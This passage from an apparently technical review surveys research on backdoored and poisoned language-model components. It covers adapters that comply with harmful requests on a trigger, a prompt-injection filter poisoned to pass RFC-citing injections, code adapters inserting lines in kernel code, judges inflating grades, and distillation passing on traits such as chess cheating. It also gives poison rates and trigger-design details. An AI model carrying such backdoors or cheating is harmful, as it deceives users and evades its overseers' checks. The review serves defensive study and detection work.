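Liu and colleagues first posted their paper in February 2024. Several of the same researchers released a much revised version, *LoRATK* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), in November 2025, with newer models and more tests. *LoRATK* examines whether an attacker could train a backdoor once and then add it to other people's adapters without further training. The attacker would upload the results as improved models for reasoning, medicine or role-play, so people would have a real reason to download them. Attackers would have many adapters to choose from, since Hugging Face listed 848 for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct alone in May 2025, 796 of them LoRA.

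The researchers trained adapters only on a hidden behaviour. When a trigger appeared, the model would comply with harmful requests, respond negatively or refuse to answer. They then combined these adapters with others trained for commonsense reasoning, medical questions and programming. The table gives averages for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct across the three hidden behaviours and several adapter layouts, using one of the paper's two recommended combining methods.

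| Useful skill | Score with the clean adapter | Score after combining | Hidden behaviour after combining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Medical questions | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
| Programming | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% |

Without any adapter, the model scored 70.4% on commonsense reasoning, so someone who downloaded the combined adapter would still get most of the promised improvement. Programming scores dropped more, falling from 34.3% to 19.7% on Mistral 7B. A user who compared the upload with the original adapter would notice a loss that large. *JailbreakLoRA*, which covers a similar attack, also reports that useful and hidden objectives tend to interfere with each other during training. The 2024 paper suggested that these objectives separate naturally, but that now appears true only for some skills.

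The hidden behaviour did not always survive either. With the simplest way of combining adapters, its success rate averaged 55.3% on the commonsense tests, and on Mistral even the method in the table gave 83.0%. *LoRATK* warns against extending its results to hidden behaviours that it didn't test. Still, its main finding means that a team that confirms an adapter's advertised skill has learned almost nothing about whether someone added a backdoor to it.

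### How much poison does an adapter need?

Lelle's May 2026 study is especially relevant to alignment components because the adapter it tests is a safety filter. The adapter turns Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a classifier that labels each prompt as benign or as a prompt injection, which is text written to make a language model ignore its developer's instructions. Lelle started with 546 ordinary training examples and added injections that opened with a citation of an internet standard (an RFC) and were wrongly labeled "benign". An attack succeeds if the filter passes an injection that opens with such a citation.

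| Poisoned examples | Share of training set | Attack success, 1.5B model | Attack success, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.9% | 0% | 26% |
| 10 | 1.8% | 2% | 85% |
| 15 | 2.7% | 31% | 96% |
| 20 | 3.5% | 73% | 100% |
| 25 | 4.4% | 100% | 100% |

The figures between 0% and 100% are averages of three training runs, except the 2% figure, which comes from one run. On the 1.5B model, the backdoor became reliable when about 4% of the training set was poisoned. The 7B model needed less poisoned data, so a larger base model gave no protection. Accuracy on ordinary prompts barely changed at any level of poisoning.

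The averages combine runs with very different success rates. Lelle varied the random seed, which determined the examples to poison, the adapter's starting values and the order of training. With five poisoned examples, the backdoor's success rates on the 7B model were 3%, 15% and 58%. On Llama 3.2 1B, 25 examples gave at most 30% in one run and at least 72% in the other two. An honest publisher who trained on poisoned data might therefore release a working backdoor or a nearly harmless adapter, depending on chance. Lowering the adapter's rank from 16 to 8 reduced the success rate on the 1.5B model with 25 examples from 100% to 53%, with no loss of ordinary accuracy.

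The filter also responded to phrases it had not seen in training. With 25 poisoned examples, citations of other RFCs worked 92% of the time, but citations of other standards in the same format worked only 20% of the time. The model had apparently learned "RFC" as the trigger, rather than technical citations in general. Llama 3.2 1B, trained on the same data, responded in its two successful runs to almost anything that began with the letters "per", the first word of the original trigger, including a nonsense phrase that started with "perfunctory". Lelle can't explain why the two models learned different parts of the phrase.

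A tester who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger may still detect the backdoor by trying similar phrases. Lelle put about 20 candidate phrases in front of injections that the filter should have caught, and looked for phrases that let unusually many through. In a test on 30 poisoned and four clean adapters, the method caught all 30 poisoned ones when the list included any RFC citations, even if the exact trigger wasn't among them. With no RFC citations on the list, it caught 25 or 26, depending on the statistic used, and missed only weak backdoors.

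A second trigger, a false claim of administrator approval, was much harder to find. The filter responded to close variants of that phrase and to almost nothing else. When the list had no close variants, the main statistic did not distinguish poisoned adapters from a clean one.

The reported absence of false alarms is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Lelle set the threshold at the highest score among the four clean adapters, so none of them could exceed it. A fifth clean adapter made in the same way would have a one in five chance of scoring highest and causing a false alarm. Something like this happened in the experiment with the second trigger, where a clean adapter scored 0.031 against a threshold of 0.025, though on a longer list of phrases.

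Lelle also looked for the backdoor in the weights without running the model. On the 1.5B model, the size of the update varied more from matrix to matrix in every poisoned adapter than in any clean one. The margin was about 1%, and it disappeared on the 7B model, where the same statistic had an AUROC of about 65%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The best of 19 statistics detected only 9 of 19 poisoned adapters, because changing the random seed altered the weights more than the poison did. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports perfect separation on Llama, Qwen and Gemma adapters, but leaves tests under more varied conditions to future work. A later section covers adapter scanners such as PEFTGuard.

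### A context as the trigger

Trying out phrases can reveal a trigger only if the trigger is a phrase. In July 2026 the security company AISLE published a test in which the trigger was the project a piece of code belonged to. For *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, Mada trained one adapter for each of five open-weight models from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, with 8 to 117 billion parameters. Mada trained the adapters to make the models repair security flaws and, in code from the Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system), also insert a harmless line that logs the word "Hacked".

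All five models inserted the line in every repair for the test's 613 kernel prompts and in none for its 328 prompts from other projects, including other operating systems. According to Mada, every repair was also correct, so a reviewer who checked only whether the flaw was gone would have approved them all.

A company ran this test itself and reported it in a post that promotes its product, so the uniform scores deserve some caution. Mada describes the largest group of test prompts in one place as four kernel files kept out of training and in another as 463 such files. If there were only four, the evidence that the models recognise unfamiliar kernel code is much weaker. The test shows how precisely an adapter can tie a behaviour to a context, but it gives little evidence of how few examples that takes, because about a third of the training examples contained the extra line. A real attacker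 would want to insert a working vulnerability, which is harder to write correctly than one fixed line.

Even so, anyone who read the whole repair for a single kernel task would have spotted the problem in any of these adapters. The pharmacy team therefore has reason to test an adapter on the drugs, languages and complaints its customers will ask about, as well as on a general benchmark.

### Safety adapters and adapters for reward models

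The pharmacy team's adapter makes an assistant refuse more firmly rather than labelling prompts, and none of these studies planted a backdoor in an adapter of that kind. One hidden behaviour in *LoRATK* makes the model comply with harmful requests, and another makes it refuse. Both still worked after being combined with useful adapters, but those adapters taught reasoning, medicine and programming rather than refusal. A refusal adapter might weaken a hidden instruction to comply, because it is trained to do the opposite on the same requests. It might equally make the backdoor harder to notice by improving the model's results on every test that lacks the trigger.

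A clean safety adapter won't reliably cancel a backdoor from another source. Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a defensive adapter on harmless answers to prompts containing the trigger, then combined it with a backdoored one. This lowered the hidden behaviour's success rate from 92.5% to 75%. Doubling the defensive data lowered the rate further but did not eliminate the behaviour, and the defender had to know the trigger in advance.

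None of these studies tested a reward model shipped as an adapter. There is no mathematical reason to expect an exception, since BA can change a score as easily as it changes the next word. A reward model is also more like Lelle's filter than a chatbot, because a backdoor has only one output to shift. This suggests that a reward model would be fairly easy to attack, but the number of poisoned examples needed is unknown.

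Lelle's probing method could be adapted to this case. A team could put candidate phrases into bad answers and check whether any raises the score. If the adapter is still a separate file, the team can score the same answers with a clean adapter for comparison, or train one itself on data it trusts. Like the filter, this check would depend on including a phrase or context close enough to the trigger.

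## What does a student model inherit from a defective teacher?

A student model usually inherits its teacher's general tendencies but not a backdoor with a rare trigger. The distillation method makes a large difference. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained students on the outputs of backdoored teachers. The hidden behaviour appeared on about 1% of triggered prompts when the students learned only from the teacher's text. When they learned from the teacher's full probabilities on ordinary instructions, the trigger that transferred best produced the behaviour on 57.5% of prompts. There are exceptions to the general pattern, including a backdoor that passed from teacher to student through lists of numbers.

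### What each method trains the student to match

Both kinds of distillation train the student to predict the teacher's next token, but they use different amounts of the teacher's prediction. Let p(v) be the teacher's probability for token v at some point in a text, and q(v) the student's probability for the same token at the same point. If the teacher wrote token y there, the losses (the quantities that training reduces) are

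sequence distillation: −log q(y)

logit distillation: Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

and training adds these up over the whole dataset. The sequence loss is low when the student gives a high probability to whatever the teacher wrote. The logit loss, known as the KL divergence, reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's for every token, including those the teacher did not write.

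Suppose the pharmacy team distils its assistant into a smaller model for phones, and a secret phrase makes the original assistant recommend one maker's brand of tablets. A customer's question happens to share a word with the phrase. The original assistant's answer begins "For a sore shoulder, you could try", and the table gives invented probabilities for the next token.

| Next token | Clean teacher | Backdoored teacher | Target in sequence distillation | Target in logit distillation |
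|---|---|---|---|---|
| ibuprofen | 70% | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| heat | 29.999% | 29.9% | 0% | 29.9% |
| the attacker's brand | 0.001% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

In sequence distillation, this example teaches the student only that the next word is "ibuprofen". The brand would appear in about one such answer in a thousand, so about three of 3,000 answers would mention it, and the team might delete those as odd. In logit distillation, every answer of this kind pushes the student to make the brand 100 times as likely as a clean model would.

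Sequence distillation is in effect a noisier version of logit distillation. If the team samples from the teacher's own probabilities and deletes nothing, the sequence loss averages out to the logit loss plus a constant that the student can't change, so with endless data the student would learn the same thing from either method. Real datasets are much smaller, and the tokens that would reveal a backdoor rarely or never appear in them.

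Neither method helps if the trigger is common in the training prompts. If the assistant recommends the brand whenever a customer mentions back pain, and the team's prompts include questions about back pain, the recommendations will be in the text, where the student can copy them but the team can also find them by reading.

### Rare triggers and common words

For some years, researchers used distillation as a defence against backdoors in text classifiers. *Transferring Backdoors between Large Language Models by Knowledge Distillation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker could get around this defence by rehearsing the distillation in advance and choosing a trigger that survived it. More than 80% of the backdoor's effect carried over to students trained on clean data. But the tests covered only classification tasks, and Cheng and colleagues assumed that the user would choose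 the same type of model and the same dataset as the attacker.

In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) studied this question in models that write free text. They collected six Llama 2 models from earlier research, each with a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Using logit distillation, they trained a clean Llama 2 7B Chat on each teacher's answers to Alpaca, a popular public set of instructions. They then sent the students 300 harmful requests with the trigger added. No student complied more than 5.7% of the time, and for three of them the trigger made no difference or slightly lowered the rate.

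Five of these teachers were poor tests because their backdoors worked only 10% to 37% of the time. The sixth was a better test, with a trigger that worked on 93.3% of requests. In the student, the same trigger worked on 2.0%.

De Muri and colleagues attribute the failures to the choice of triggers. Attackers normally pick rare words so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, and these words appeared in at most about 1% of Alpaca's instructions. Without the trigger, the teacher behaves almost exactly like a clean model, so even its full probabilities contain almost no information about the backdoor.

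De Muri and colleagues then tested triggers made of words that are common separately but seldom occur together. The full trigger almost never appears in the distillation data, so the teacher's text looks normal. But each word on its own shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly toward the hidden behaviour, as in the sore shoulder example, and logit distillation copies the shift. To check this explanation, they removed every instruction that contained any of the words, then gradually restored those instructions. The more they restored, the more of the backdoor the student acquired.

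The table gives results for two hidden behaviours: complying with harmful requests and answering in French. All the students learned from Alpaca prompts, the dataset the attacker had expected.

| Teacher and student | Complies, with trigger | Complies, no trigger | French, with trigger | French, no trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B to Qwen 2.5 3B | 63.3% | 45.3% | 49.7% | 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% | 5.1% | 62.8% | 1.9% |
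| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 21.1% | 68.6% | 3.3% |

The French backdoor transferred cleanly, even to a student from another company. The harmful backdoor transferred only between the two Llama 2 models. The Mistral student complied just as often without the trigger, so it inherited weak refusals rather than a backdoor. Weak refusals also explain most of the Qwen student's 63.3%. The teachers complied only about 4% of the time without the trigger, so in these two cases a defect that depended on the trigger in the teacher became a general one in the student. Distillation itself may cause some of this, since in the paper's main tests, on Llama 3 models, students of clean teachers also answered about 10% of harmful requests.

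An attacker also has to guess roughly what data the user will distil on. In one comparison, a trigger chosen for Alpaca worked 23.9% of the time in a student distilled on Alpaca, but only 7.8% of the time in one distilled on real chat logs and 8.9% in one distilled on programming tasks. De Muri and colleagues report better transfer to unexpected datasets in their main tests, where they used the best trigger they found for each dataset.

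### Four channels compared

De Muri and colleagues tested only logit distillation, so their work can't show how much the choice of method matters. Mansurov and colleagues varied both the method and the data. They distilled Qwen3 1.7B into itself and into a 0.6B model, and a 4B Gemma model into itself and into a 2B one. For data, they used either 3,000 ordinary questions from the public Dolly dataset or 3,000 number sequences. The backdoor made the teacher refuse requests that contained the trigger, and it worked at least 98.5% of the time.

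For comparison, they trained teachers on two multiple-choice science tests, GPQA (graduate level) and ARC-Challenge (school level), and checked whether the students' scores rose. The table gives averages over the four students.

| | Sequence, numbers | Logit, numbers | Sequence, questions | Logit, questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggered refusals, best trigger | 1.1% | 5.0% | 1.1% | 57.5% |
| Triggered refusals, all four triggers | 2.1% | 9.9% | 1.3% | 31.0% |
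| Gain on GPQA (points) | 3.2 | 1.9 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Gain on ARC-Challenge (points) | 2.4 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

Sequence distillation passed on essentially none of the backdoor, since the students already refused about 1% to 2% of triggered requests before any distillation. After logit distillation on ordinary questions, refusal rates with the best trigger ranged from 19.0% in the smallest Qwen student to 85.5% in the larger Gemma student. That Gemma student refused only 4% of requests without the trigger, so it had inherited the link between the trigger and refusal, not just a general tendency to refuse.

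The best trigger was made of common words, as De Muri and colleagues would predict. But a rare made-up word still reached 41.5% in the same Gemma student, which doesn't fit their account. Mansurov and colleagues do not discuss this as a conflict because they describe the earlier study as sequence distillation, although both studies used logits. The hidden behaviours may explain the difference. Any chat model can already refuse requests, whereas De Muri and colleagues' students had received safety training that opposed the behaviour they were supposed to inherit.

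The teachers had learned to refuse with one fixed sentence, but the students' inherited refusals were worded differently. A search for the exact sentence gave a success rate of 0% for every student, including the one that refused 85.5% of the time. Mansurov and colleagues found the refusals only because they had another model judge the answers. Even a team that knew the exact output of a teacher's backdoor could miss the inherited behavior if it searched a student's answers for that output.

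Test knowledge passed through all four channels, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. Mansurov and colleagues repeated the distillation into the smallest Qwen model with a control teacher that had not been trained on the tests. On GPQA, the student given number sequences from the test-trained teacher scored only 1.5 points higher than the student given sequences from the control teacher, a difference of three questions out of 198. The gap on ARC-Challenge was 8.9 points, which is more convincing. The researchers ran most settings only once. The Gemma students also gained almost nothing on ARC-Challenge, though the larger one already scored 89% there.

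### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it continue sequences of random numbers, and discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers. A student trained on the remaining answers, without the instruction about owls, came to prefer owls. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broad misaligned behaviour can pass from teacher to student in the same way. This effect is called subliminal learning, and it makes inspecting the data an unreliable way to keep distillation safe.

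In the original experiments, the effect required a teacher and a student with the same base model. To see why, suppose the teacher's weights are the shared starting weights plus a small change Δ. On any prompt, the teacher's output differs from the student's by roughly g · Δ, where g lists how strongly the output responds to each weight. One training step moves the student's weights by a multiple of (g · Δ)g. The overlap between that step and Δ is a multiple of (g · Δ)², which can't be negative. So a small step never takes the student further from the teacher's trait, whatever the prompt is about.

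Suppose a model has two weights, and the teacher differs from the student only in the second, which controls its love of cats, so Δ = (0, 1). One number prompt has g = (1, 0.1) and another has g = (−1, 0.1). Training on these prompts changes the student's weights in proportion to (0.1, 0.01) and (−0.1, 0.01). The changes to the first weight cancel and the changes to the second add up, so the student becomes a little fonder of cats. A model with a different starting point responds to the same prompts through different weights, so there is no reason to expect the small changes left after cancellation to add up to a love of cats.

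Later experiments mostly support the shared-base condition. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model to count letters, then trained other models on its answers to unrelated instructions. A student from the same base improved at letter counting from 27.3% to 44.1%. A student from Nvidia's Nemotron family scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control student, although it could learn to count letters when trained directly. Mansurov and colleagues' smaller students are a possible exception, since a 0.6B model can't have the same starting weights as a 1.7B one. However, models in one family share much of their training, which might be enough for transfer.

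A teacher's ordinary prose can also carry a preference that filters miss. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer et al., 2026) describes an effect called phantom transfer. A teacher with a hidden preference for, say, the United Kingdom answers everyday instructions. Researchers then delete every answer that mentions the country or that a judge model, told what to look for, flags as suspicious. Students trained on the remaining answers still pick up the preference, even if their base model differs from the teacher's. Follow-up work found faint traces of the preference in the remaining text, and people could often identify the preference by reading it. So this seems to be ordinary learning from very weak hints, and using a different base model does not protect against it.

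### The dispute over the cause

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect comes from training students with low-rank adapters, as most experiments had done. They found that preferences transferred best at middling adapter ranks, poorly at very low and very high ranks, and not at all when they trained all of the student's weights.

They also found that the effect depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation). A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves 50.4% of the time at its best rank when tested with the system prompt used in training. With an empty system prompt, the rate was 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. The trait behaves somewhat like a backdoor, with the system prompt as its trigger. A team that tests a student under a different system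 prompt from the one used in training could miss it.

Feng and colleagues replied in November with evidence that the pattern across ranks arose because Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank. Low ranks need a higher rate. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 adapter named cats 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights trained. With 500,000 sequences, training all the weights also produced a strong preference for cats. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) also found the trait in students trained this way.

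LoRA makes subliminal learning much stronger on small datasets, but these results contradict the claim that LoRA causes it. Small teams are still at risk because they would typically use an adapter and a modest dataset. However, Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that brought out the trait most strongly in each case, so 87% is closer to the maximum than to what a typical user would get.

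They propose that anything that pushes a student toward simpler solutions strengthens the transfer, such as a low rank or a penalty on large weight changes. More distinct examples have a similar effect because they are harder to memorise, while the teacher's underlying preference is still one simple change that fits them all. For high-rank students, training on 10,000 examples 40 times strengthened the transfer much less than training on 25,800 different examples twice. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which irrelevant changes cancel only if the prompts vary.

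*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) seems to contradict Feng and colleagues' results. It reduced the transfer with a penalty that keeps the student's outputs close to the base model's, applied most strongly early in training. The results may differ because Feng and colleagues mostly penalised changes in the weights rather than in the outputs. But they also found that penalising changes from the students' original outputs increased transfer in a related setting, where the students learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers. For now, a developer can't assume that cautious training settings will stop a student from inheriting its teacher's traits.

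Hadley and Gultepe (2026) conclude in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that the signal in the numbers travels largely through accidental connections in the weights, which teacher and student have in common only if they started out the same. They were testing whether the numbers carry meaning. For instance, a model that loves cats might write more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. Noise should drown out meaningful associations, but it made the transfer 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model.

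This would explain why the student and teacher must share a base model, and why filters fail, since the numbers contain nothing a reader could recognise. Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that the evidence is still thin. They tried one kind of noise on two models, mostly with eight animals. They showed that extra noise strengthens the effect, but this doesn't prove that noise causes it in an ordinary model.

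According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), the instruction to love owls acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, which is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push it toward some behaviour. In this account, the student learns a similar vector. Hadley and Gultepe found a similar vector in the student only when they had used a vector to create the teacher's preference. When they used an instruction instead, the student acquired the preference but nothing resembling the vector. The findings may differ because the two works studied instructions and models that behave differently. Results vary a good deal between models. For example, Nief and colleagues saw no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, while Hadley and Gultepe's Llama 3.1 students named the teacher's animal almost every time.

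### Broad shifts and rare conditions

Whatever the mechanism, most of these results fit the rule that students easily inherit properties that affect nearly everything a teacher writes, but do not easily inherit those that depend on a rare condition. A fondness for cats slightly changes the probabilities in every answer, so every example contributes. A backdoor changes those probabilities only when its trigger appears.

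Students also seem to pick up broad changes before specific ones. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave teachers 30 different favourite colours, and similar sets of cities and animals, and measured how the students' preferences changed. A teacher that liked emerald could multiply the student's probability of answering "green" by more than its probability of answering "emerald". In 75.3% of 900 cases, some other answer gained more than the teacher's favourite. Early in training, the students shifted toward a group of related answers, and only later toward particular ones. A team that knew a teacher's exact bias and tested the student only for that could therefore find nothing, even though a related bias had grown.

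In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues separated the broad part of a skill from the specific part. They trained a teacher to reproduce an arbitrary function that takes four numbers and returns four others. Then they trained students on the teacher's word lists and its answers to everyday instructions, with every digit removed. A student trained on the text alone learned to reply with four numbers every time, but its numbers were no more accurate than guessing the average. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities learned both the format and part of the function, accounting for 38% of the variation in the answers, compared with 92% for the teacher.

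The rule is weakest for logit distillation, which passed on backdoors in tests by De Muri and colleagues and by Mansurov and colleagues. Dubiński and colleagues also passed one on using number sequences. Their teacher answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. They trained students on the teacher's probabilities for about 90,000 number sequences, with no names and no French. The students then answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and never on prompts with men's names or no name. They also answered in French on 20.2% of prompts with women's names the teacher had not been trained on, so they had learned something about women's names in general.

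Sequence distillation reduces this risk without removing it. In a further test, Dubiński and colleagues trained the student on plain text, using 4.5 million sequences, 50 times as many as in their main test. The student showed no sign of the backdoor until it had trained on about 3.4 million examples, as one would expect if sampled text carries the same signal with far more noise. French then appeared on up to 17.0% of prompts with women's names, falling to 8.5% by the end of training. The teacher and the student's adapter also differed from those in the main test, so the factor of 50 is only a rough guide. Mansurov and colleagues' near-zero results for text came from 3,000 examples, and commercial distillation datasets can be much larger.

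These experiments were also designed to make the backdoor more likely to transfer. For the 90,000 sequences, Dubiński and colleagues kept only the half of the answers most typical of the backdoored teacher, which no honest developer would do. They restricted the adapters to one part of the network because this strengthened the transfer. Even so, results for individual students ranged from 15.0% to 38.8%. The experiments show that a conditional behaviour can pass through unrelated data, but they don't measure how often this would happen in practice.

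The same work found that a general tendency to misbehave transferred much more strongly. A teacher that cheated in nearly every attempt at a chess game produced 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games. The original model cheated in 10.9%, and students of comparable non-cheating teachers cheated in at most 7.3%. Skewed values and weakened standards of behaviour are therefore the inherited defects most likely to pass through distillation.

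The pharmacy team's phone model is smaller than the assistant, so the two can't have the same starting weights, and the purest form of subliminal learning is unlikely. The team can lower the risk of passing on a backdoor by distilling from text rather than from logits, though the student will learn less from each example. Neither method would stop the phone model from picking up a preference for one maker's tablets that shows in the assistant's ordinary answers. The team should therefore test the phone model directly for skews and weak refusals, using the system prompt it will have on customers' phones. A good result would not show that the assistant is safe, because a backdoor in the assistant may have failed to transfer. It also would not rule out a defect designed to activate during a user's own training, and lineage tests may not link the phone model to its teacher. Later sections discuss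 these last two problems.

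## How do reward models and judges inherit defects, and do they pass them to the policy?

A reward model keeps some of the values of the language model it was built from, and a judge can contain a backdoor that triples its scores. Whether the policy acquires the defect depends largely on whether the defect needs a trigger. A general preference, such as one for flattering answers, affects the score of every answer the policy tries during training, so it passes to the policy fairly easily. A preference that needs a trigger often doesn't reach the policy. In a 2023 experiment, putting a backdoor in the policy took about ten times as much poisoned data as putting one in the reward model. No published study appears to have followed a defect from a public base model through a reward model into a policy, so the evidence covers only one or two of these steps at a time.

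### Turning a language model into a reward model

*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes the usual recipe. The developer takes a fine-tuned language model and adds a small layer on top that outputs a single number, the score. If h(x, y) is the list of numbers that the model computes after reading a prompt x and an answer y, then

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

where w is a new list of weights. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, w has 4,096 entries. Every other number in the reward model starts out as it was in the download, although training then adjusts it.

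The model then trains on ranked pairs of answers. The standard loss uses the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

P(chosen answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))))

loss = −log P

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, P is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, P is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

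This loss depends only on score differences within the pairs in the dataset. If no pair bears on whether "freedom" is a better answer than "love", the ranking of those words will depend mostly on what h already contained. The labels record which answer was preferred but not why. If the better answers happen to mention one brand of tablets, the loss falls whether the model learns to reward quality or the brand.

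A judge has no such added layer and outputs its grade as text, so any quirk in how the original model processes an answer can directly affect the grade.

### Values left over from the base model

As the first section described, Christian and colleagues found different leanings in Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. They used exhaustive token search, which scores every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a complete answer to a prompt and then sorts the tokens by score. Because the search covers every token instead of a sample, it is certain to find the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring one-token answers.

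The main comparison used scores for a smaller set of words, taken from lists that psychologists compiled to measure two broad kinds of value, "agency" (individual goals) and "communion" (relationships with others). The question had 54 phrasings, half asking for the best thing in the world and half for the worst. Llama-based models leaned more toward agency for the best thing, and more toward communion for the worst, than Gemma-based models did. A model that gave certain words high scores regardless of the question would not produce this reversal.

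The averages were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the higher group would exceed a random one from the lower group about 61% of the time. So the two families differ on average but overlap a great deal. Even the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3. The Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and 0 agency words.

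The ten models are also less independent than they look. Three are Skywork releases, three come from another developer's GRM series, and URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B descends from a Skywork model. A quirk of one developer's data could therefore appear in several of the models. Christian and colleagues addressed this by looking for the leaning in the underlying language models and by training new reward models.

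For the first, they turned the training formula from the first section around. If training with a reward r changes one model into another, then the reward must be, up to a constant and a scaling factor,

r(y) = log(new(y) / start(y))

The same calculation works for any two language models, so it can also give the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama. Christian and colleagues weighted each token's result by the average probability that the two models gave it, which removes tokens that neither model would write. They compared every pairing of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" got a higher implied reward than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size, so choosing a bigger base model would not avoid the problem.

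For the second, they trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same preference data with the same settings. With about 77,000 pairs from Skywork's public dataset, the gap between the two models was widest at the start and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. They then repeated the training on different amounts of data from another source. The source made little difference, but more data narrowed the gap, and it took about 100,000 pairs to bring the two models close together.

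That figure does not apply to every base model. A reward model built on Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma one, and its gap with the other two remained after 100,000 pairs. On the Skywork data the gap seemed, if anything, to widen. The GRM reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their loss includes an extra term that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and this term may also preserve the base model's values. Its effect is uncertain because nobody has trained the same models on the same data without it.

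The controlled experiments are good evidence that reward models inherit values from their base models, but they cover only one-word answers to a narrow type of question. Christian and colleagues trained their own models with low-rank adapters, which may preserve more of the base model's leaning than full training would. They did not train a policy, so they infer an effect on assistants from the words that scored highest. This inference is reasonable, but the size of the effect remains unknown.

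### Backdoors in judges, filters and rerankers

In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of deliberately corrupting a judge. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B to grade answers from 1 to 5 and poisoned 10% of its training examples so that it would give high grades to answers containing a trigger. They trained a second model to include the trigger in everything it wrote, then had the judge grade that model's answers to 80 questions. The table shows results for a rare-word trigger and three levels of control over the judge's training data.

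| What the attacker controls | Average grade, clean judge | Average grade, poisoned judge | Share of top grades, poisoned judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of some examples | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1% |
| Text and grades of random examples | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| Text, grades and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 94% |

The answers were poor; OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini graded them at about 1.6. An attacker with full control raised the average grade from 1.4 to 4.6 by poisoning just 1% of the examples.

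Full control is the natural setting to assume for a judge downloaded from a stranger, since whoever publishes a model has chosen all of its training data, although Tong and colleagues regard it as the least realistic of the three settings. The first row is closer to an honest publisher who collected text from the web, and the attack mostly failed in that setting.

The backdoor was harder to hide with some triggers than with others. The clean judge gave the same grade as GPT-4o-mini on only 42.5% of ordinary answers. When the attacker had full control and used the rare-word trigger, the backdoored judge's agreement was 45.0%, so a routine check would not have revealed the backdoor. With triggers based on writing style or sentence structure, agreement fell as low as 24% to 25% in some settings.

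The attack also requires the trigger to appear in the answers the judge grades. A backdoored judge would grade the pharmacy team's checkpoints normally unless some of them produced the trigger, so an attacker would probably also have to supply another part of the assistant, such as the refusal adapter. This would be unnecessary if the trigger occurred naturally in good answers.

Safety filters and rerankers (models that sort search results by relevance) had the same weakness. Before poisoning, a small Llama-based filter already passed 45% of triggered unsafe prompts as safe. Poisoning 10% of its training data raised that share to 83% (89% in the paper's abstract), while its accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at 92.7%. The BERT-based reranker placed a document with the trigger first for 96.9% of 6,980 queries, compared with 0.7% for a clean document.

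Merging repaired the grading judge surprisingly well, even though both merged judges had backdoors. Tong and colleagues averaged its weights with those of a second judge, trained from the same base to pick the better of two answers. The average grade fell from 4.90 to 1.62, the share of top grades fell from 94% to 0%, and agreement with GPT-4o-mini rose to 53.8%. Further training on clean data was less effective, with an average grade of 2.79 and 6% of answers still receiving the top grade. Adding worked examples to the judge's prompt barely helped.

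Tong and colleagues explain the repair as dilution, the mechanism described in the section on merging. This explanation is incomplete, because Arora and colleagues' backdoored models diluted one another's different triggers, while the rare-word experiments apparently used the same trigger in both judges. Perhaps dilution still occurred because the triggers produced different hidden outputs, a top grade in one judge and a choice between two answers in the other. Tong and colleagues did not design their backdoors to survive merging, so the 0% result does not show how well merging would work against an attacker who did.

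### What perfect training would do to the policy

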